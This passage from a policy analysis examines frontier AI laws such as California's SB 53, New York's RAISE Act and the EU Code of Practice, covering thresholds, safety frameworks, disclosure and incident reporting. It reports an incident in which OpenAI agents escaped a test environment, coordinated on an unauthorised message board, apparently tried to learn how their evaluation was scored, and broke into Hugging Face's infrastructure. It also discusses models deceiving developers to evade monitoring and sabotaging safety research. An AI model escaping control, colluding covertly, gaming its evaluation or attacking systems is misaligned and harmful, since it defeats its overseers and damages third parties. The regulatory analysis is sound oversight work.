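It is also unclear which computation should count toward a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include computation used to generate artificial training data, or count a failed stretch of training twice if it had to restart from an earlier point. If a model continues to learn while customers use it, all the computation used to run it might count as training. States could answer these questions differently, and a company near the threshold would have a reason to choose the counting method that kept it below.

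Rules still use training compute as a test because the alternatives are also flawed. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, whereas dangerous capabilities may be unclear until training has finished. A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous capabilities would also give companies a reason not to look for them.

### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that a characteristic of the company should determine whether the rules apply. They draft an illustrative rule for developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. They think a spending threshold would need fewer revisions than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models and legislators can follow those changes more easily. A high threshold would also exempt start-ups and let a government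 with few technical experts concentrate on the five to ten American firms they believed were at the frontier in 2025.

They also want the duties to apply to the company's activities as a whole, because some risks don't come from the properties of any one model. An employee could sabotage a safety system, or a foreign government could steal an algorithm and use it to train its own model. A developer might run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold, and get a system more dangerous than one large model. The developer might also combine a capable agent that has little knowledge of biology with a weaker model that has a lot. Rules for individual models would miss these dangers, and rules for particular uses would often apply too late, since a customer can't detect or repair a tendency to deceive that a model acquired during training.

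One argument for regulating AI developers rather than individual models compares banks with drugs. A drug's composition stays the same after manufacture, so an agency can review the product. A bank can make a sound financial product risky overnight by mismanaging the rest of its business, so regulators supervise the bank itself. On this argument, an AI service is like a bank because its safety depends on continuous monitoring and defences against new attacks.

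Disclosure would also become simpler. A law that requires a report for each new model has to define how much a developer must change an existing model before it counts as new. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company would report at regular intervals on any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and report separately before a decision that carried substantial extra risk. Both requirements would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new system.

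A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. But banking and labour law can already treat related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that this would be easy to notice. SB 53 adopts part of this approach. Its revenue test includes affiliates, and large developers must describe their internal governance and how they protect unreleased models. However, these rules apply only if a company trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP.

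### Small firms and open releases

The entity approach has a gap, because a threshold of $1 billion in research spending would leave both the start-up and the biology firm without any duties. Legislators could cover the start-up by lowering the threshold, but any threshold high enough to exempt ordinary small businesses would also exempt a firm that trained a dangerous model for less than $1 million.

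Open releases create a different gap. Under SB 53, deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so a frontier developer that publishes an open-weight model must also publish a report. Someone who downloads the model and removes its safeguards probably has no such duty, because whether they count as a frontier developer depends on how much computation they themselves have used or intend to use. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose latest models in October 2025 were below the 10^26 threshold. US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American models. This is good evidence that weakly protected models can fall outside the law, but the tests didn't establish that DeepSeek's models could cause a catastrophe.

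Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, but argue that the largest developers would still create the newest risks and need their own rules. They admit they have no "very good answer" for everyone else. They suggest investing heavily in resilience, and are wary of restricting who may possess powerful models because this would limit personal liberty and be hard to enforce without international agreement.

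Rules that cover only large developers address loss of control better than misuse. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to one of the largest developers, and a rule for such companies would apply to the next incident of that kind. A terrorist, by contrast, can use any model that is good enough, including an old or stolen one. For misuse, rules on large developers mainly provide early warning, because a dangerous capability will often appear in their models before it appears in cheaper ones. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

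### Changing the thresholds

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power. Under the final law, the Department of Technology must send the legislature any recommended changes to the definition by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It has to consider whether a company could tell before training that the law applied, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the result. New York's first recommendations are due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. In all three states, changing the threshold would ordinarily take a new statute. In the EU, the European Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block.

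In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed new thresholds in AB 1, which she introduced on December 7, 2026, before the department's first deadline. The bill would also place outside evaluators inside large developers. It would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *RTFB* (2026). The heavier duties would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026). The hypothetical start-up would then have the same duties as the large laboratory, while the biology firm would still not be covered.

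Replacing revenue with spending will probably remain useful longer than lowering the compute threshold, because a company can spend heavily on dangerous research for years before it sells anything. The lower threshold will become outdated as the old one did, and it can weaken a spending test that depends on it. For example, SB 27, another California bill from the same week, counts only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP, and Lifland and colleagues warn that companies could escape its limits by moving their research to smaller models.

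## What developers must publish, and whether they follow it

SB 53 requires large developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. How well this works depends on how much the developers commit to and whether outsiders can tell if they comply.

### How a company's policy becomes binding

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer has five main tasks:

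1. It writes a safety framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics.
2. It publishes the framework on its website and puts it into practice.
3. It reviews the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.
4. It publishes a transparency report before or at the same time as it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model.
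5. It complies with its own framework and makes no materially false or misleading statements about whether it has done so.

The ten topics include the usual core of a framework: capability thresholds, safeguards, and a review of both before release or extensive internal use. The framework must also explain how the company uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft, responds to critical safety incidents, and manages the risk that a model in internal use will get around human oversight. The other topics are recognised standards, internal governance, and the process for updating the framework.

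A smaller frontier developer's transparency report only has to give basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments under the framework, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a new model. Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

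Suppose a company states in its framework that it tests whether each model can help a novice make a pathogen, and that any model scoring above 60% needs a filter for dangerous biology questions before release. A new model scores 70%. If the company releases it without the filter, it has broken the law, even though no legislator or regulator asked for a filter. If it installs the filter but leaves the test out of its report, it has broken the duty to publish. The ban on false statements has an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but the duty to comply with the framework has no such exception.

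The word "approaches" weakens the statute. A company can describe its approach to outside evaluation by writing that it may consult outside evaluators when it thinks this appropriate, and then release a model without consulting any.

The rule on changes is also loose, because its wording doesn't require a company to publish a weaker threshold before releasing a model that the old threshold would have held back. A court might decide that only the published version counts, but legislators could have written that into the statute.

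### What other laws and proposals require

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, has the same ten topics but requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules and consider further publication requirements. New York can therefore define "in detail" later without passing another statute. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power over the contents of frameworks.

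Illinois copied California's topics, but the version of SB 315 that the state Senate approved also requires developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. The Illinois General Assembly says this is meant to help people verify claims about models. Developers must also publish a redacted version of the yearly audit report. DWT argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers offer the same models throughout the country.

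The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, sets out one way to do it. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and submit a report on each covered model before putting it on the market.

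The Code is much more specific than SB 53 about what a framework should contain. Signatories have to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also define measurable risk tiers, compare each model with them and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, meaning one that "goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR, 2025). However, the public sees less than in California, because signatories only have to publish summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

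Anthropic's July 2025 proposal for a federal or state transparency law came chronologically between these models and was close to SB 53 in substance. It would require the largest developers to publish a "secure development framework" covering weapons of mass destruction and harm from models acting autonomously, and a system card for each model. It would also make it illegal to lie about compliance. Anthropic kept the requirements general, arguing that methods for testing models were changing too quickly to be written into a statute.

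The U.S. Congress' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8094, would direct the FTC to write rules requiring developers to describe their training data, the computation they used, the model's limitations and its performance on tests in twelve areas, including weapons, cybersecurity, elections and housing decisions. Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced it in March 2026. The bill would cover models with more than 10 million monthly users as well as those above 10^26 operations, but it would exempt "fully open-source" models without defining the term. Unlike SB 53, it would not require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

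AI companies had asked for one federal rule instead of several state ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. H.R. 8094 as introduced would not give them that, because it has no clause overriding state laws.

| Law or proposal | What the developer publishes | Permitted redactions | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Framework on ten topics; report with each new model | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or to comply with other laws | The public; only the state receives summaries of internal-use risks |
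| RAISE Act (New York) | The same topics "in detail"; the same reports | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The same topics; machine-readable risk summaries; audit report | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, but an auditor sees the unredacted versions |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information | The AI Office receives the full framework and reports; the public sees the summaries |
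| Anthropic's proposal (2025) | Framework; system card for each model | Sensitive information | The public |
| H.R. 8094 (US House bill) | Training data, computation, limitations and test results; no framework | Cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or to comply with federal law | The public, on company and FTC websites; only the FTC receives sensitive details |

### How much the frameworks commit companies to

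*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed assessment of the frameworks. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, they quoted the relevant text and explained their reasoning.

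Their ideal framework starts with a risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm that the company will accept. The company then translates this tolerance into pairs of measurable conditions. For example, if a model can guide novices through more than half the steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure, the safeguards must stop at least 99.9% of attempts to get that help. If the company can't meet that requirement, it stops development or deployment. An outsider could use such a rule to predict what the company will do and later check whether it did.

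No company came close to this ideal. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best existing practice among the twelve on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every company's best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
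| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The governance gap is the hardest to excuse, because a company doesn't need new science to appoint a risk officer or involve its internal auditors. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Risk analysis is more difficult, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

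Most companies also scored near zero on looking for dangers outside the categories they had already listed. For loss of control, they tended to describe research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation. SB 53's duty to justify material changes addresses only this last problem.

These scores rate companies' documents, not their conduct. A company with a poor framework may run excellent tests, and one with a good framework may run poor tests. The scoring involves judgement, and Siméon Campos, a co-author, also led the work that produced the benchmark. Comparing a young industry with nuclear power also sets a demanding standard. But the low marks for precision matter a great deal for SB 53, because it requires a company to follow its own framework. The company can abandon any good practice it hasn't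 written down without breaching that framework.

The study appeared in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law improved the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first overall and OpenAI first for risk assessment, while xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. Mistral, the leading European AI company, came last despite the EU's stricter rules. The index covers research, governance and current harms as well as frameworks, so it is only indirect evidence about the disclosure laws. It suggests that requiring companies to publish frameworks has not brought them all up to a common standard.

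In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, also published in December 2025, the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall reflects new questions and newly included companies, so it doesn't prove that the same firms became much more secretive. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and how people use their models after release. SB 53 doesn't require any of this in a transparency report, whereas H.R. 8094 would require companies to disclose information about training data and compute.

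### The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

In May, OpenAI published a new framework, the Frontier Governance Framework. According to Forlini, under this framework the company would assess each new model in four categories: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It would assign each model a tier from one to three in each category, and each tier would require certain safeguards. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards mentioned the tiers or had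 a section corresponding to any of the four categories.

The cards did contain assessments under an older policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the policy's highest category, which means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously. But the older policy has no category for loss of control, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI released Astra less than two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

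OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. It added that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. OpenAI was in effect saying that the two documents describe one process, but it didn't explain why the tiers were missing.

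OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is less definite than the accusation suggests. It names the four categories but defines tiers for only three. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Most of the loss-of-control tiers are exploratory too. OpenAI says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and does not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model.

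The accusation doesn't depend only on the tiers. OpenAI also says in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, and that it documents the results in the transparency reports that SB 53 requires. The statute also requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they carry out under their frameworks. If OpenAI assessed Astra's loss-of-control risk under the framework, it should have published a summary, and if it didn't assess that risk, it appears to have departed from the framework.

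The evidence for the accusation therefore varies by category. The accusation is weak on harmful manipulation, because OpenAI never committed to tiers for that category. On cyber offence, the "critical" rating is similar to the new framework's top tier, so readers received much of the information under another name. The accusation is strongest on loss of control. OpenAI might answer that it tested part of this risk under the Preparedness Framework's category for AI self-improvement, which the new framework treats as one source of loss of control. That would still leave out deception and escape from human control, unless other results in the system cards covered them.

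OpenAI wrote the framework to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU Code, so its four categories are the ones the Code requires. A promise made to satisfy European rules is therefore part of a document that California can enforce. This is an unexpected strength of SB 53, but it may also lead companies to write a separate, more cautious document for each government.

### Why vague promises are safest

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies can choose their own rules and then only have to follow them. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that fails a named test until an outside evaluator has approved its safeguards, and another promises to apply "appropriate" safeguards to models that pose "unacceptable" risks. If both release the same dangerous model, the first has clearly broken the law. To show that the second has too, California would have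 to persuade a court that no reasonable company could have thought the safeguards appropriate.

In February 2026, the Midas Project said that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, had crossed OpenAI's "high" threshold for cybersecurity without the safeguards against misalignment that the Preparedness Framework specified. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require these safeguards only when high cyber risk came with long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. OpenAI may well have meant this from the beginning, but it wrote the unclear rule, interpreted it when releasing the model, and benefited from that interpretation. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 contains no equivalent rule.

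OpenAI splits its policies between two documents, which could have a similar effect. It names the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, and says that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. California can therefore enforce the first document directly, but OpenAI might be able to depart from the second without violating its legal framework. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still covers both. Any company could use such a split to make ambitious promises in one document and cautious ones in the other.

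Companies also have reasons to write a precise framework that have nothing to do with penalties. It can reassure customers, attract safety researchers and protect a company from the accusation that it is hiding something. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also tiny for a company of this size, so the fine alone gives it little reason to weaken its promises. A public finding that it broke the law would probably worry it more. The vague language that Stelling and colleagues found dates from before SB 53 took effect, so the law did not cause it, though it did give companies a new reason not to fix it.

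The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that companies should not be allowed to set the standards or to judge whether they have met them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Audits would help, but an auditor deciding whether a company took "appropriate" steps faces the same difficulty as a court.

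The most direct remedy is to set minimum contents for frameworks. A legislature or regulator could require measurable thresholds, name the risks every company must assess, and make each company say in advance what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. The EU Code already does much of this, and New York could do it by regulation. California has not yet decided how detailed frameworks should be, and Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* warns that such early choices will affect how the state manages risks for years.

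The SaferAI study's results suggest that regulators could start by requiring practices that at least one major developer has already adopted, since it would be hard to call those impossible. But this would give companies a reason not to be the first to adopt a better practice, because it might become mandatory for everyone. Fixed requirements can also become outdated, which was the reason for letting companies write their own frameworks. Reviewing the minimum requirements every year would reduce this problem, but regulators would need staff who understand the tests.

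Standard formats would solve a smaller problem, which is that omissions are hard to spot. The legislature says in SB 53's opening findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary, but the law lets each company put its report inside any larger document it chooses. If every report had to list the company's thresholds, the model's result against each one and the safeguards applied, a missing loss-of-control assessment like the one the Midas Project found would appear as a blank line that readers could see for themselves.

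Reporting results on a common form doesn't make them comparable if companies use different tests. In its comments on OpenAI's governance plan, the Institute for Security and Technology noted that comparable transparency reports depend on methods that do not yet exist, including metrics for loss of control. Governments could still require every company to report the same facts now, such as which tests it ran, on which version of the model and with what result. They could add common tests as researchers develop them.

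In August 2026, a few weeks before the Midas Project's accusation, OpenAI also said in a post on SB 53 that the rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

### Trade secrets, security and free speech

Publishing some information would do harm. A precise account of how a filter detects questions about pathogens could help people evade it, and a full description of a training method could help a competitor or a foreign government copy the model. SB 53 therefore lets companies redact trade secrets and information that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing the redacted information, and keep the original text for five years.

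The company decides what to redact, and nobody has to approve its redactions before publication. This requires considerable trust, since an embarrassing test result can also look like a trade secret. H.R. 8094 is stricter because it doesn't list trade secrets as a permitted reason for redaction, even for closely guarded information about training data. In most cases, a better solution is to give regulators or auditors a fuller version than the public gets. The EU AI Office and auditors in Illinois can see details that the public cannot, so companies can disclose sensitive information without publishing it.

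The US First Amendment sets another limit by restricting the government's power to make people and companies speak. The Supreme Court held in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) that a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services, if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome. Courts examine a rule much more strictly if it makes a company express opinions on disputed subjects.

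Companies have already used this distinction against a California transparency law. AB 587 required large social media platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made platforms take public positions on contested political questions. California settled the case in 2025 and agreed not to enforce the requirement.

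SB 53, like AB 587, makes companies describe their own policies. California can argue that test results and security practices are facts about a product, which is a good defence of the transparency reports. That defence is weaker for the parts of a framework where a company must say which capabilities could cause a catastrophe, because experts disagree about that and the company may not believe any of them could. Standardised factual reporting would therefore make the law easier to defend and harder to satisfy with vague language.

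The first major lawsuit against an AI disclosure law challenges AB 2013, California's older statute on training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that by requiring summaries of that data, the law would take its trade secrets without compensation and compel it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. That ruling was preliminary, and it does not settle whether SB 53 is constitutional, because a summary of training data is easier to present as plain fact than a company's views on catastrophic risk.

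The federal government could bring its own challenge. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify those that might violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosures.

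## Incident reports, confidential reports and whistleblowers

Frontier AI laws also provide for private reports to governments, because some warnings are too sensitive to publish and others are too embarrassing for companies to publish willingly. Developers must report certain incidents, large developers must summarise the risks from models they use internally, and employees who report dangers have some protection against retaliation. The incident rules had their first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. California said the break-in did not meet the threshold for a report.

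### What developers have to report, and how soon

SB 53 calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident". In the text that AGORA reproduces, the term covers four kinds of event:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), or alteration or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
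3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

The clauses on weights and loss of control apply only if someone is hurt. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model but had not yet used them, the developer would probably not have to report the theft.

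The clause on catastrophic risk sets a much higher bar, because the term means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A risk of harm on that scale has hardly materialised if the harm is far smaller, although someone could argue that any harm from an autonomous cyberattack is enough.

Only the clause on deception can produce a warning before anyone is hurt. It also relies most on the judgement of the developer, who has to decide whether its model was deceptive and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

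New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) uses the same four clauses but gives developers less time. In Europe, the AI Act itself requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The European Commission issued a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Code of Practice, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, sets a different deadline for each kind of harm.

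| Rules | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
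| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

Oddly, the Code allows companies more time to report a death than a cyberattack. A likely reason is that an attack can spread while the company investigates, whereas establishing that a model contributed to a death may take longer.

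When a deadline starts matters as much as its length. In California the 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. In New York the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Suppose a company has strong evidence of an incident on March 2, but its investigators don't finish investigating until March 20. In New York the report would be due by March 5. In California the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on March 20, so the report would be due on April 4. The EU Code also rules out this argument, because a developer has to report once it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the incident.

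California requires a report to give only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend it later. Companies that have signed the EU Code must also describe the harm, the chain of events and their response. They must update the report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then submit a final version with a root cause analysis within 60 days. For an agency trying to prevent another incident, that analysis is more useful than a quick first report.

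Developers send most California reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which normally coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. In the 24-hour cases, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. The office must review what developers send, and it may share reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. There are so few frontier developers that the summary may have to be vague to keep them anonymous.

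### The Hugging Face incident under each set of rules

The July incident happened during an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. The company's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, in the legal publication Lawfare). Many copies of the models were working at once as agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

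OpenAI made the incident public itself. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state considered it below SB 53's reporting threshold. The definition makes this easy to understand:

- **Weights:** Nobody reported a death or injury, so this clause could not apply even if the agents had reached a frontier model's weights.
- **Catastrophic risk:** The attack was of a kind that SB 53 covers, because a model evaded its developer's control and carried out a cyberattack. But the known harm was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion.
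- **Loss of control:** OpenAI lost control of its agents, but again no one was hurt.
- **Deception:** This clause comes closest. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and the exception for tests may not help the company, since an evaluation of hacking ability is not designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI could still argue that escaping is different from deceiving, or that the episode did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

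The deception clause is unclear enough that officials have described the law differently. The office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who wants to amend SB 53, considers it unclear whether any incident of the past year was reportable, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). By then companies had disclosed dozens of incidents in which they lost control of a model. If the office that oversees a reporting law and the legislators who want to amend it can't agree on what it covers, a company's lawyers can usually find a reason not to report.

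New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference, because its definition of an incident is the same. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, so Hugging Face could have reported the break-in to the state. But it would have had to explain why the break-in qualified, and the office may choose not to review public reports. California obtained more information when its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reported. The attorney general later sued the company, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

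Under the EU rules the result was different. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, and Bastians and Herbosch conclude that it was reportable under the AI Act. Under the Code of Practice, a serious cyberattack must be reported within five days even if it injures nobody.

Bastians and Herbosch also warn that future incidents may not be reportable. The European texts give several reasons for concern. The Code lists cybersecurity breaches, but it is voluntary, and where its terms differ from the Act's, the Act's definitions prevail. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that exposed some files but caused none of these would be hard to fit into that definition. The Act also exempts research and testing on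 a model before its release, although companies that sign the Code promise to report incidents throughout a model's life. If a target's defences stop an attack, there may be no harm to report, even if the escaped agents were as dangerous as July's.

### OpenAI's request and the proposed amendments

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against in 2025. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, it was the first major developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's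 development.

OpenAI's new definition matters more than the extension to unreleased models. SB 53's incident rules already apply whether or not a model is on the market, and the state's reporting form must include a question about internal use. The extension would help with a model partway through training, which might not yet have used the 10^26 operations that make it a frontier model. But the Hugging Face incident wasn't covered by SB 53 mainly because it did too little harm. OpenAI's definition includes the word "could", so it would cover the attack without requiring any injury.

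The definition is still narrow. It would leave out an agent that sabotaged its own developer's safety research, because no other organisation would be involved. It would also leave out an attack that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing any confidential information.

OpenAI may also have a commercial reason for the request. It said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), said that large companies may be able to absorb such costs when their competitors cannot. This is a good reason to look closely at which companies a monitoring duty would cover, but not to reject monitoring, since legislators could limit the duty to large developers, as they did with safety frameworks.

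Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, would lower the threshold in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. That change alone would not have made the July incident reportable, because there were no known injuries. The bill would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents, according to Lost Coast Outpost. That requirement would have covered the July incident. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, supports amending it.

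### Reports on models in internal use

A developer may use a model for months before the public hears of it. During that time the model may write the company's code, generate training data or help evaluate other models. If it were misaligned, or if someone had tampered with it, it could bias safety research, leave weaknesses in software or corrupt the training data for its successor. Outsiders can test a released model, but they usually depend on the company for information about an internal one.

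California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose and tell the office about. In New York, the state's AI office must agree to any schedule other than quarterly. Both states keep the summaries confidential and limit which officials can read them.

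Neither law specifies what a summary should contain, so a company could comply with a page stating that it assessed the risks and found them acceptable. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more useful approach, which would cover every model that does "privileged" work inside the company, meaning work that shapes its research or core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. This is sensible because a public chatbot becomes more dangerous when it has access to the code that trains the next model.

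They group the information into four categories. The last column shows what a government could learn from each.

| Category | What the developer would report | What a government could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research ability; the share of internal computing they use | How far the company is ahead of what outsiders can see |
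| Usage | The models' tasks; how long they work without human direction; how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews | How much damage a mistake could do before someone notices |
| Safeguards | Monitoring and other controls; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misalignment | Whether the company would catch a model that misbehaved |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour; how often the company reviews its rules | Who would act on a warning, and how |

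Because companies may object to such a long list, Charnock and colleagues choose four priorities: the behaviours a company watches for and how it would respond, any large differences in capability between its internal and public models, its safeguards, and the share of training changes that experts review.

The question about expert review shows how a few numbers could serve as a warning. Suppose a developer reports in spring that experts check 80% of the changes to its training process, and in autumn that they check 20%. The company may have a good explanation, such as better automated checks, but the regulator would know to ask about the drop. The company would not have revealed anything about how it trains its models.

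Charnock and colleagues would require a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company significantly changes how it uses its models. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce. Reporting on changes is more informative, but it relies on the company to notice them. Using both is better than SB 53's quarterly schedule alone, because an internal model can improve a lot in three months. But the combination also creates a new argument over what counts as "significant", which the proposal leaves to later work.

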